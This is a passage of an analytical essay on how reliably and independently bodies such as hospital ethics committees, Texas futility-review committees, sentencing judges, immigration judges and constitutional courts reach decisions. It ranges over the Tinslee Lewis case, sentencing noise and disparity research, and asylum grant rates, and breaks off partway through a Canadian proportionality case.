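A dying patient may also benefit from treatment that cannot save him. If the man with the stroke had wanted to stay alive until his brother arrived from abroad, two extra days on the ventilator would have been a success, but the trial would have counted them as waste. If he had dreaded machines, one extra day would have been too many. Talking families out of treatment regardless of the patient's wishes would also have reduced the number of days, so the result doesn't show whether the consultations respected those wishes.

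People's approval doesn't settle it either. Relatives may be grateful that a painful argument has ended, however it ended, and the patient usually can't be asked. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of reported outcomes, includes one study at a Nashville hospital in which 37 of the 88 respondents were ethicists evaluating consultations they had worked on.

A better test would start with people who had recorded their wishes in detail before they fell ill. Researchers could then see whether patients who had a consultation got the care they had asked for more often than those who did not. This would measure how well consultations protect a patient's choices, which is a large part of their purpose. It would not cover patients who left no instructions, whose care is often in dispute.

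### Disagreement among consultants

Fox had studied the reliability of ethics consultants' advice before she began her surveys. In 1993 she and Carol Stocking published a study in which consultants considered the same patients in a persistent vegetative state, the condition Karen Quinlan was in, and said what life-prolonging treatment they would recommend. Their recommendations differed because they weighed the same information about each patient differently.

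In the study, individuals answered questions about patients on paper. A real committee discusses the case and meets the family, which could bring its members' opinions closer together or, if one person dominates, push the whole group to an extreme. There is little research on real committees. *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, which examines how American and Japanese experts analysed the same Alzheimer's case, notes that very little research compares consultation across countries.

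Testing whole committees would also be harder than sending a protocol to 20 research boards. A second team would have to interview the same frightened relatives, who might answer differently after talking to the first. Researchers could instead give the second team a recording of the first interview, but then that team could not ask its own questions.

The disagreement about values has persisted. Cantor once assumed that *Quinlan* would resolve most such cases. He expected that people would write down which mental states they would find intolerable, and that a consensus would emerge to stop treatment in those states, including advanced dementia. Forty years later he admitted that this had not happened. Some doctors and hospitals still believed in prolonging life, even for severely demented patients who had not wanted it.

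### Dependence on the hospital

The hospital decides how much time and money its committee gets. *Data on ethics programs fill knowledge gap* reports that large hospitals were among the most likely to name a lack of resources as their ethics programmes' greatest challenge. Most members do ethics work on top of a clinical job, so a nurse who criticises a surgeon's plan may have to work with that surgeon the next day. Risk management representatives, like those on Irvine's team, have a professional duty to consider lawsuits against the hospital.

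A hospital can have reasons both to shorten and to prolong a dying patient's treatment. If it receives a fixed fee for the patient, it saves money when the patient leaves intensive care sooner, and the Schneiderman trial suggests that consultation can shorten these stays. But fear of a lawsuit from the family gives the hospital a reason to continue treatment. *High intensity end of life care remains the default at hospitals* describes research in which clinicians reported that administrators and ethics committees had sometimes undermined their attempts to scale back treatment they thought was doing no good. This counts against the idea that committees simply help hospitals save money, but it doesn't prove capture, since the committees may have been right and the clinicians wrong.

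People may have less reason to capture a committee that can only advise. Unlike a drug company waiting for a research board's approval, a hospital can usually act without its ethics committee's consent. Doctors who dislike the advice can ignore it, which is easier than pressuring the members.

This is a reasonable argument about deliberate pressure, but a committee can come to favour doctors without any. It depends on requests for its work, and if these come only from the treating team, doctors who are often told they are wrong may stop asking. Fox and colleagues note that some services have used the number of consultations as a proxy for quality. By that measure, a committee that lost requests because it disagreed with doctors would look worse.

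The freedom to ignore advice also helps some people more than others. The stroke patient's doctors can reject a recommendation and keep treating him as before, but his son has no control over the ventilator. If the committee agrees with the doctors that the ventilator should be removed, the son may have only a few days to find a lawyer, and the hospital can show the judge that its ethics committee supported the doctors.

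## Texas: a hospital committee whose decision binds

In Texas, a hospital committee can settle a dispute like the one over the stroke patient even if the family objects. Suppose the son had the legal right to decide for his father and wanted him to stay on the ventilator. Under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999, the doctors can refuse and have a hospital committee review the refusal. If the committee agrees with the doctors and no other hospital accepts the patient before a deadline, the doctors may remove the ventilator, and the law protects them from liability. Texas was the first state to create such a procedure outside the courts.

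Texas adopted a procedure for resolving disputes over "futile" treatment at a time when many people had given up on defining the term. The law professor Thaddeus Pope, in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (2016), recounts how doctors, lawyers and bioethicists had argued about the definition since the late 1980s. They more or less agreed that treatment with no physical effect is futile. But a ventilator usually does keep the patient alive, and the dispute is about whether doctors should use it to do so.

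### The procedure of 1999

Section 166.046 of the state's health code sets out the steps. Justice Birdwell, in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center* (2020), an appeals court ruling, describes how they worked before lawmakers amended them in 2023. For the stroke patient they would have gone like this:

1. The doctor in charge refuses to follow the son's decision, and the case goes to an ethics or medical committee. The doctor may not sit on it, and the ventilator stays on during the review.
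2. At least 48 hours before the committee meets, the hospital tells the son about the review. It gives him a statement of his rights and a state list of providers and groups that might help with a transfer.
3. The son may attend the meeting.
4. The committee gives him a written explanation of its decision, and he can have copies of up to 30 days of his father's medical records.
5. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must try to find someone willing to take the patient and must keep treating him for ten days.
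6. After that the hospital may remove the ventilator, but it must normally continue pain relief.

Pope notes that the law did not specify whether the son could bring a lawyer or question the doctors. The state list was not much help either, since in December 2016 it contained three health care providers, four law firms and two advocacy groups.

A court could extend the ten days only if it found a reasonable expectation that another doctor or hospital would take the patient. On the usual reading of the law, it could not consider whether the committee was right. In a 2005 case that Pope describes, a Texas court treated medical evidence as irrelevant because the hospital's committee had already decided.

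The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Liability for Failure to Effectuate Directive* protects doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure from civil claims, criminal charges and discipline by a licensing board. They can also refuse treatment without using the procedure, but then they may have to show that they met the professional standard of care, which is hard to define in intensive care. The procedure is attractive because it protects those who follow it even if they are wrong about the patient.

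### How often hospitals use it

Until 2023 hospitals did not have to report their use of the law, so the evidence comes from scattered surveys. The earliest is *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003), by the doctor Robert Fine and the lawyer Thomas Mayo. Pope summarises the early figures from Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas. The hospital had 14 futility disputes in the year before the law and 36 in the 16 months after it. In 29 of the 36, the family promptly agreed to stop treatment. Another five went through the formal procedure. In three of these the family agreed once they had the committee's report, and in two the patient died during the ten days. Pope does not account for the remaining two of the 36.

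He also collects four later sets of figures. A dash means that he gives no number.

| | 200 hospitals, 1999–2004 | 16 large hospitals, two to five years each | 202 hospitals, 2007–2012 | Memorial Hermann, Houston, 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 256 | 65 | 30 | 34 |
| Committee agreed with the doctor | – | – | about 70% | 30 (88%) |
| Family then agreed to stop | 71 | – | – | 3 |
| Patient transferred | 30 | – | 6 | 4 |
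| Patient died while waiting | 78 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Hospital stopped treatment | 33 | 27 | – | 15 |

Hospitals did not always use this power. In the first survey, they kept treating 45 patients after the ten days had run out, even though the committee had sided with the doctors. The 16 large hospitals used the procedure in only 65 of their 974 futility disputes, or 7%.

It is unclear how often hospitals used the procedure. The Texas Hospital Association's survey found 30 uses in six years among 202 hospitals, while Memorial Hermann alone had 34 in about 14 years. Pope doubts that the association's figures are representative. He also thinks counting formal cases understates the law's influence, because families who know the hospital can overrule them may give in earlier. Fine, who defends the law, has written that such families "are not in control of the situation". Some may be relieved that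 someone else has made the decision, and others may see no point in fighting.

### What a high agreement rate can prove

Committees side with the doctors in more than 70% of cases, according to the studies Pope cites. This could mean that committees approve refusals without scrutiny or that the doctors are usually right. Suppose doctors refer 100 refusals and are right in 90. A careful committee that judges 95% of cases correctly would agree with the doctors about 86 times and block nine or all ten of the mistaken refusals. A careless committee that approved 86% of refusals without reading the files would agree just as often but block only one or two of the mistaken ones. Doctors also choose which cases to refer and probably hold back the ones they expect to lose.

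Hospitals that refuse to take the patient are not giving an independent second opinion on the committee's decision. Few hospitals want a patient whom another hospital's committee has already ruled on, and they may refuse because of the cost or a shortage of beds. This weakens the search for another hospital as a check on the committee, since the check assumes that the committee was probably right if nobody will take the patient. The later German boards that approved a protocol after the first had reviewed it were not giving independent opinions either.

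Patients' outcomes provide little more evidence of whether the committees judged correctly. When a hospital removes a ventilator and the patient dies, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. Patients whose treatment continued provide better evidence. In the survey of 256 cases, eight patients improved enough for the hospital to reconsider, which shows that some of the original judgments were too pessimistic.

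### Tinslee Lewis

Trinity Lewis gave birth to her daughter Tinslee in February 2019, about eight weeks early. Tinslee had a severe heart defect, and her heart filled 90% of her chest. Surgeons at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth operated several times, but months of ventilation scarred her lungs. After a crisis in July, she needed constant ventilation and deep sedation. Even a nappy change could make her oxygen level plummet, and nurses then had to pump air into her lungs by hand.

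Tinslee's doctors concluded that further surgery could not help her and that treatment was only prolonging her suffering. Some nurses chose shifts when they would not have to care for her. Her mother did not believe that Tinslee was suffering as the staff described or that she was beyond hope. Hospitals in Boston and Houston reviewed the case and declined to take her, agreeing that more surgery would not help.

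In late September the doctor in charge asked for a committee review. On Friday 25 October the hospital notified Lewis of a meeting the following Wednesday. Birdwell records that 22 of the committee's 25 members attended, 19 of whom worked for the hospital. None of the committee's doctors who attended had treated Tinslee. The committee heard from her doctor, her mother and her grandfather, then deliberated in private for 30 to 45 minutes and decided unanimously that treatment should end. Nobody transcribed the meeting, and the chair later testified that the committee followed no particular standards of evidence. Lewis received the decision late the next evening, with a deadline of 10 November. That gave her six working days to find another hospital, and none agreed to take Tinslee.

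Lewis sued on the last day, and a court temporarily ordered the hospital to keep treating her daughter. In January 2020 the trial judge refused to extend the order until a full trial, but in July an appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's life or liberty without due process, or a fair procedure, but this rule does not normally bind a private hospital. The majority held that it applied here because the hospital was using the state's powers to overrule a parent and to decide what counts as a lawful way to die. According to the Texas Second Court of Appeals' *Summaries of Civil Opinions and Published Criminal Opinions Issued* (2020), the dissenting judge replied that such decisions concern the public but have never belonged exclusively to the state.

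The court found that Lewis would probably succeed in showing that the procedure had been unfair in her case, and it ordered treatment to continue until a trial. Medical Futility Blog (2020), which Pope writes, overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found the provision unconstitutional. The blog also pointed out that on appeal the hospital argued only that it did not have to meet constitutional standards, not that its procedure met them. The Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in October 2020, and the US Supreme Court declined in January 2021.

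Tinslee went home on 7 April 2022, aged three, with a portable ventilator and round-the-clock nursing. AP's *Texas girl at center of life support battle leaves hospital* reports that doctors had switched her to a breathing tube through her neck, which helped her improve. This account comes from Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that had campaigned for her. Her mother had withdrawn the hospital's permission to discuss the case.

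The doctor in charge had testified that Tinslee would probably die within six months even with treatment, but she lived longer. The committee had accepted the doctors' view of her condition, and another hospital's committee might not have caught the mistake, since specialists in Boston and Houston had been pessimistic too. This looks more like an error that experts shared than like noise. The committee may still have acted reasonably on what it knew in 2019. Her survival doesn't settle whether the months of crises and sedation were in her interest, which her mother and the nurses had disagreed about.

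### Judge in its own cause

Pope's main objection is that a hospital's own committee decides whether the hospital's doctors are right. He takes no position on whether doctors should ever be able to stop treatment without consent. In the survey of 200 hospitals, 56% had a separate committee for these cases. Half of those committees had five members or fewer, and most consisted entirely of doctors and administrators. Memorial Hermann's committee had four doctors, including the chair, and three nurses, all from its own staff.

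Pope also worries about the hospital's financial interest. He notes that one large Houston hospital stopped treating at least seven patients who had no public or private insurance. He also describes Kalilah Roberson-Reese, who suffered brain damage at Memorial Hermann after her breathing tube fell out. Within days the hospital began the procedure for ending her treatment. She had used up her Medicaid coverage, and her side argued that the hospital had a financial motive and might be hiding its own mistakes. These allegations do not prove capture, but a committee of hospital employees is badly placed to dispel them.

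According to the hospital, Medicaid had paid $24 million in Tinslee's case by 2021. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram quotes the hospital as saying it "has never considered finances when making an end-of-life decision". That may well be true, but a family cannot check it when the committee deliberates in private.

Independence, notice, reasons and appeal matter more when a committee's decision is binding. Two days' notice of a binding meeting may leave a family no time to find a doctor with a different opinion, whereas the same notice of an advisory meeting is only an inconvenience. A vague explanation is also a bigger problem, because a family needs to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it.

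Pope would have judges check only whether the hospital followed a fair procedure and had substantial evidence for its decision. He thinks they lack the medical knowledge to decide these cases afresh and would be too slow. American hospitals already work under a similar arrangement when they discipline doctors, and he argues that patients should get the same protection.

The law's defenders argue first that continuing painful treatment that cannot help harms a patient who is unable to object, and forces doctors and nurses to inflict that harm against their consciences. Medical experts made this argument about Tinslee in The Texas Tribune's *Texas anti-abortion activists take on baby Tinslee's life support case* (2020). Doctors who fear a lawsuit generally give in to the family. Treatment also tends to continue when a dispute goes to court, because judges order it to continue while they consider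 the case, and the patient often dies before they rule. Fine and Mayo also describe the Texas process as collaborative rather than adversarial, according to Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes*.

These are good reasons for having a quick procedure that can end in a refusal, but they do not explain why the hospital's employees should run it. In Ontario, an outside tribunal, the Consent and Capacity Board, hears such disputes. The argument from suffering also assumes that the committee has judged the suffering and the prognosis correctly, both of which Tinslee's mother disputed.

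### The 2023 amendment

In 2023 the legislature changed the procedure through House Bill 3162. The Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'* describes long negotiations among doctors, hospitals, Catholic bishops, disability advocates and anti-abortion groups. The resulting bill passed the House by 136 votes to 1 and the Senate by 31 to 0, according to LegiScan's *TX HB3162* (2023), and took effect that September.

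| | Before | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | 7 days, in writing |
| Wait before treatment may stop | 10 days | 25 days |
| Patients covered | Included patients able to speak for themselves | Only patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate |
| Criteria for the committee | None listed | A list of factors it must consider |
| Reports to the state | None | Required for each case |

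The factors the committee considers include whether treatment would cause pain that outweighs its benefit, whether it fits the prevailing standard of care and whether it goes against wishes that the patient clearly documented. According to House Research Organization's *HB 3162*, the committee also may not count a disability the patient already had unless it bears on whether the treatment is medically appropriate. The committee must consider the patient's well-being without judging the patient's quality of life, a distinction that two committees could easily draw differently.

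The new deadlines would probably not have saved Tinslee without a court. Her mother had five days' notice and would now have seven. Tinslee was still at Cook Children's more than eight months after the committee's decision, so 15 more days would probably not have been enough to find her a place elsewhere. The amendment also changed notice and criteria more than it changed the independence of the review, since an ethics or medical committee still reviews the doctor's refusal.

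The reporting rule could eventually replace the scattered surveys. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes*, hospitals have 180 days from notifying the family to file a report, and the state must publish combined figures every April. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) says that the state received no reports between September and December 2023. Hospitals may still have used the procedure in that period, because even one that started it on September 1 had until the end of February 2024 to report it. The document's cover is dated April 2025, but it contains no figures for 2024.

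## Judges given similar cases: criminal sentencing and asylum

Researchers can ask many judges to sentence the same offender from a written case description, whereas it is hard to bring one dying patient's case before two hospital committees. They can also compare judges' real decisions, because judges decide most of their cases alone and many courts assign cases at random.

Until 1987, American federal judges could choose almost any sentence below the legal maximum, and higher courts rarely reviewed their choice. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, called this power "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. He complained that some judges gave draft evaders the maximum sentence while others gave them almost no time in prison. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, so he helped organise an experiment.

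### Fifty judges and the same files

In the spring of 1974, 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont received the same case files by post and returned the sentences they would have given. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, analysed the results. The main part of the experiment used 20 real files, with names and places changed, which the organisers had chosen to be typical of the courts' work. Four of them give an idea of the range:

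| Crime | Sentences compared | Harshest | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 45 | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 48 | 18 years and a $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Tax offence | 48 | 3 years and a $5,000 fine | 1 year and a $5,000 fine | 3 months and a $5,000 fine |
| Perjury | 48 | 1 year and a $1,000 fine | 2 years' probation and a $500 fine | $1,000 fine |

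Disagreement was widespread, so a few eccentric judges cannot explain these gaps. In both the extortion and the robbery case, at least six judges chose 15 years or more and at least six chose five years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the person to prison at all. Experienced judges disagreed about as much as new ones. The judges of one New York district normally discussed each sentence with two colleagues before passing it. Years of these discussions had apparently not given them a common approach, since they still differed widely when each judge worked on these files alone.

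The judges knew that nobody would go to prison, so they may have taken less care than usual, and they never met the defendants. They may also have made different assumptions about parole. At the time a parole board could release prisoners early, and under the sentences in the extortion case, the man's wait before he could first apply for parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a later reanalysis which concluded that much of the apparent disagreement came from judges' different ideas of how long a defendant would actually serve. This is a good objection to the ranges in years, but it doesn't explain why judges disagreed about whether to imprison someone. The experiment also left out a real source of disagreement, because every judge read the same probation officer's report.

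### Level noise and pattern noise

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used data like these to divide judges' errors into parts. They started from a standard formula in statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the judgments and the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average judgment and the right answer. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how far they typically fall from their average. Suppose the right sentence is 5 years and three judges give 4, 7 and 10. Their errors are −1, 2 and 5 years, so the mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 10. The average sentence is 7 years, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. The squared noise is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The squared bias and squared noise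 add up to the mean squared error, 4 + 6 = 10.

If the right sentence were 12 years instead, the bias would change but the noise would not. Researchers can therefore measure noise without knowing the right sentence, which is useful because people disagree about what punishment is for. Under the formula, reducing noise also reduces total error if the average sentence stays the same. But a sentence that is two years too long counts as the same error as one that is two years too short, and many people would not consider them equally bad.

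Noise among judges, which Kahneman and his co-authors call system noise, has two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from some judges being harsher than others on average. Pattern noise comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases, as when one is harsher on fraud and another on drugs. The book's main example is a later survey in which 208 federal judges sentenced 16 invented cases. Kahneman told UBS that the variation was "really appalling". The average sentence was 7 years, and level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years. System noise, which combines the two, was therefore √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. If the sentences follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by about 3.8 years on average, more than half the average sentence.

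Pattern noise seems to have mattered even more in the 1974 experiment. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient in each of 13 cases. Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average rank within three places of the middle, but most of these judges' ranks varied widely from case to case. One gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Only two judges were consistently harsh and one consistently lenient. Differences between the judges' average ranks account for less than a fifth of the variation in rank, and they would account for about 8% by chance alone. The two experiments' results may differ partly because a ranking gives a difference of a few months in a minor case as much weight as a difference of ten years in a serious one.

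A court could reduce level noise by telling its harshest judges how they compare with their colleagues. This wouldn't help much with pattern noise, because a judge who is severe on tax fraud and mild on drug use may look average overall. Such a judge may also have good reasons for the difference, though defendants have no say in which judge's reasons apply to them. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge could probably explain all their sentences rationally and consistently, but that the explanations would differ from judge to judge.

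Averaging reduces both kinds of noise. If three judges sentenced each person independently and the court used the average, system noise in the 208-judge survey would fall from 3.4 years to 3.4 / √3, or about 2 years, but any bias the judges shared would remain.

### Hungry judges

A judge may also decide the same case differently on different days. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on two occasions. Kahneman and his co-authors call this occasion noise. A survey that shows each judge each case only once cannot separate occasion noise from pattern noise.

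*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the most famous evidence of occasion noise among judges. It covers 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges who led parole boards in Israel. Most of the prisoners wanted parole or a change in its terms. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, but the rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then take the easier option of leaving things as they are.

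This shows that a break changes verdicts only if the cases just before a break are like the cases just after it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that they were not. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. They succeeded much less often than prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

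The length of cases provides another explanation. Granting a request took about seven minutes on average and refusing one about five. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and doesn't want to overrun. She takes a file that looks like a quick refusal and leaves a more promising one until afterwards. The last case before lunch will then nearly always be a refusal, even though hunger hasn't affected any decisions. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that such planning could produce much of the observed drop. Judges may still decide worse when they are tired, but we can't tell from the original study by how much. A better test would assign cases to times of day at random.

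### The sentencing guidelines

In 1984 Congress limited judges' discretion by creating a commission to write binding sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Liberals supported the change because they wanted equal treatment, and conservatives because they wanted an end to lenient sentences. A judge finds the sentence in a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the crime on one axis and the offender's criminal record on the other. Each box contains a range, such as 33 to 41 months, whose top is at most about 25% above its bottom. A judge could go outside the range only if the case was unusual in a way the guidelines had not adequately considered, or if the prosecutor confirmed that the defendant had helped to convict others.

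To test whether this reduced noise, Anderson and colleagues compared judges in courts that assigned cases at random. With enough cases, each judge should receive a similar mix of crimes and offenders, so a difference between two judges' average sentences must come mainly from the judges or from how others respond to them. The expected difference between two judges in the same court fell from about 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93.

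This method detects only level noise, which is the difference between judges' average sentences. If one judge is harsh on robbers and another on fraudsters, their averages may be the same even though each defendant's sentence would depend on which of them heard the case. The gap of 3.9 months is therefore a poor guide to how differently two judges would have sentenced the same person. However, most of the variation in sentences came from the cases themselves. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites another study, by Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, in which the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation before the guidelines and 1.24% afterwards.

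The guidelines may not explain the whole drop in disparity between judges. Congress introduced severe minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues also measured the sentences that judges announced, not the time that people served. Before the reform that created the guidelines abolished parole, the parole board used its own grid to decide when to release prisoners, so it may already have evened out much of the difference between harsh and lenient judges.

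Some of the discretion that judges lost passed to agents and prosecutors. An undercover agent can raise a sentence by arranging to buy more drugs, and a prosecutor can raise it by choosing a more serious charge. Local policies on rewarding defendants who cooperated also varied widely. In 1994 judges reduced sentences for cooperation in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Agents and prosecutors mostly make these decisions out of public view, whereas judges pass sentence in open court.

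### Uniform but unjust

Critics of the guidelines also argued that judges can all give the same sentence and still be wrong. The best-known example is the 1986 drug law, which set a five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack cocaine or 500 grams of powder cocaine. Crack defendants were mostly Black, and many people thought the difference was indefensible. Judges who applied the law faithfully would have given consistent sentences with the same bias.

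Between 1986–87 and 1988–93 the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero. If 29 months was the right average, the rise would have added 6² = 36 to the squared error, while the smaller gap between judges would have removed only about 7, assuming a bell curve. If 35 months was the right average, sentences became more accurate on average as well as more consistent between judges. The guidelines didn't cause the whole increase, because drug cases also made up a growing share of the courts' work.

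In a 1996 survey, 73% of federal trial judges said that mandatory sentencing guidelines were unnecessary. They had seen the cases that the guidelines handled badly, but they were also being asked about a limit on their own power.

### Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the constitutional right to a jury trial because they let judges increase a sentence based on facts no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory. In two 2007 decisions, it told appeals courts to defer more to trial judges and allowed those judges to depart from the guidelines solely because they disagreed with a policy, such as the treatment of crack cocaine.

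Differences between judges grew again after *Booker*. According to Yang's 2013 draft, being sentenced by a judge one standard deviation harsher than the court's average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. The published version (Yang 2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants, also found that the differences had doubled. Democratic and female judges were more likely to use their new discretion, and judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system.

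Yang also found that prosecutors were probably an important cause of the differences between judges' sentences. They seemed to decide when to charge crimes that carry mandatory minimum sentences partly according to which judge had the case. Taking discretion away from judges would not stop this and might give prosecutors even more influence.

The differences have lasted. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019), which writes the guidelines, compared judges in the same city and found that variation had increased in 25 of 30 cities since the years just after *Booker*, although the increase slowed after 2011. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges, measured against their city's average, was 63.8 percentage points in Philadelphia and 6.9 in Oklahoma City.

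TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 people between 2016 and 2020. TRAC is a research centre that began at Syracuse University and publishes court records. In half of the 159 courthouses, the judges' median sentences differed by 16 months or more, and in five they differed by more than five years. In seven courthouses, all the judges had the same median. The comparisons are not adjusted for the kinds of cases each judge handled, which may explain some of the gaps.

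If some judges refused to apply the crack rule while others followed it, *Booker* made sentences less consistent but may have brought the average sentence closer to a just one. In a 2010 survey, 75% of trial judges thought the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Advisory guidelines let judges depart from a bad rule in individual cases, but this helps only defendants whose judge happens to disagree with the rule.

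### Refugee Roulette

Asylum protects people who would face persecution in their own country for reasons such as religion or political opinion. In the United States, immigration judges decide many asylum claims. The judge often has little evidence beyond the applicant's own story, so the decision can depend on whether the judge believes it.

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) examined about 140,000 decisions by immigration judges over four and a half years. They could not give every judge the same file, so they compared how judges in the same court, where clerks generally assigned cases at random, decided claims from applicants of the same nationality. They also focused on countries with many applicants and fairly high success rates, so that claims with little chance before any judge would not hide the differences between judges.

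In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If their cases were similar, the two would have disagreed about at least 83% of them, and more if the stricter judge granted any claims that the other would have denied. This pair was extreme, but Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues found large differences in many courts, and among the asylum officers who decide some claims before they reach a judge.

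Female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%. Judges who had worked for the immigration authorities granted it less often than others. Applicants with lawyers won asylum much more often, though lawyers may choose the stronger claims. In 2016 GAO compared judges again, this time adjusting for applicants' nationality, legal representation and other characteristics, and still found large differences between judges.

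Immigration judges have a more definite legal test to apply than the research boards that reached different verdicts on the same protocol. They still disagree widely, perhaps because much depends on how far they trust a frightened applicant. It is also hard to find out who was right, because American courts don't normally learn whether someone a judge sent home was persecuted there.

### Judges whom the government can dismiss

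The federal judges who sentence criminals hold office for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, part of the executive branch. The attorney general appoints them and can overrule their decisions, and lawyers from another part of the government argue against the applicant in their courtrooms.

In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed dozens of immigration judges. Many said they received no reason. The Justice Department replied that judges must be impartial and that it has to act when one shows a systematic bias for or against either side. It also accused the previous administration of using the courts to grant a de facto amnesty. The department recruited new judges and brought in military lawyers to serve as judges temporarily.

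The share of asylum claims granted fell by about half in the same period, from about 38% of those decided in August 2024 to about 19% a year later, according to court records compiled by TRAC. The drop could be a sign that judges who can lose their jobs decide as the government wishes, but there are other possible causes. The rate had already been falling in 2024, under the previous administration. In April 2025 the department encouraged judges to reject legally inadequate applications without a full hearing, and new rulings narrowed the grounds for asylum. The mix of applicants may have changed too.

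The dismissals alone could hardly have halved the rate. If the government had removed the most generous tenth of the judges, and they had granted 70% of claims while their colleagues granted 35%, the overall rate would have fallen only from 38.5% to 35%. Most of a fall to 19% would have to come from new judges, different cases, new rules or a change in how the remaining judges decided. Some of those judges may have become stricter to protect their jobs, but we can't tell from a drop in the overall rate whether they were afraid or were following new law.

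A stronger test would follow individual judges who kept their jobs and compare their decisions on similar claims before and after colleagues in the same court were dismissed. If they became stricter than judges in courts without dismissals, and the law changed in the same way for both groups, fear would be a more likely explanation.

The government's concern about bias has some basis, since a judge who grants 88% of claims and one who grants 5% of similar claims can't both be applying the law correctly. But a high grant rate doesn't show which of them is wrong, and the department already had a way to correct individual mistakes. If its lawyers think a decision is too generous, they can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which can reverse the decision and give reasons without removing the judge.

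## Constitutional courts and disputed values

Judges who decide sentences and asylum claims apply laws that other people wrote, but in judicial review, judges can set aside a law that breaches the constitution. Constitutions tend to protect rights in a few broad words, such as "freedom of conscience and religion", so judges must decide what those words require when a right conflicts with something else people value.

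### The Hutterites' driving licences

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009) is a useful example because the two sides agreed on most of the facts. The Wilson Colony is a rural community of Hutterites, Christians who hold their property in common. Its members believe that the Second Commandment's ban on making likenesses forbids them from willingly having their photograph taken. From 1974 Alberta put photographs on driving licences but exempted religious objectors. It ended the exemption in May 2003 because it wanted every driver's face in a database, so that software could catch people applying for licences under false names. At the time 453 people had licences without photographs, and about 250 of them were Hutterites.

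Members of the colony sued the province. They could sue because the new rule affected them directly, making them choose between breaking a commandment and giving up driving. Some countries, including Poland, also let the president or a group of legislators challenge a law that does not affect them personally.

The colony relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects freedom of religion. Its members said that some of them had to drive to sell produce, fight fires and take children to the doctor, and that their self-sufficient way of life depended on driving. They offered to accept licences without photographs, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". Alberta did not dispute that their belief was sincere, but argued that each licence without a photograph gave criminals a chance to impersonate the holder. It was willing to leave the photographs off the licences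 if it could keep them in the database, but the colony refused because its members would still have to be photographed.

A trial judge ruled for the colony in 2006, and Alberta's Court of Appeal agreed by two votes to one in 2007. The province then appealed to the Supreme Court, which also received arguments from four other governments and from civil liberties, human rights and Christian groups. In July 2009, more than six years after the rule changed, the Supreme Court ruled for the province by four votes to three. Across the three courts, six of the eleven judges sided with the colony, but it lost because four of the five who sided with the province sat on the Supreme Court.

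### The proportionality test

The Charter allows "reasonable limits" on rights if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. Canadian judges decide whether it has done so with a test from a 1986 case, *R. v. Oakes*. It is one version of the proportionality test, which courts in many countries use. Once the judges are satisfied that the limit has a basis in law, they ask four questions:

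1. Legitimate aim: is the law's goal important enough to justify limiting a right? Chief Justice McLachlin, who wrote for the majority, and Justice Abella, who dissented, both thought that preventing identity theft was.
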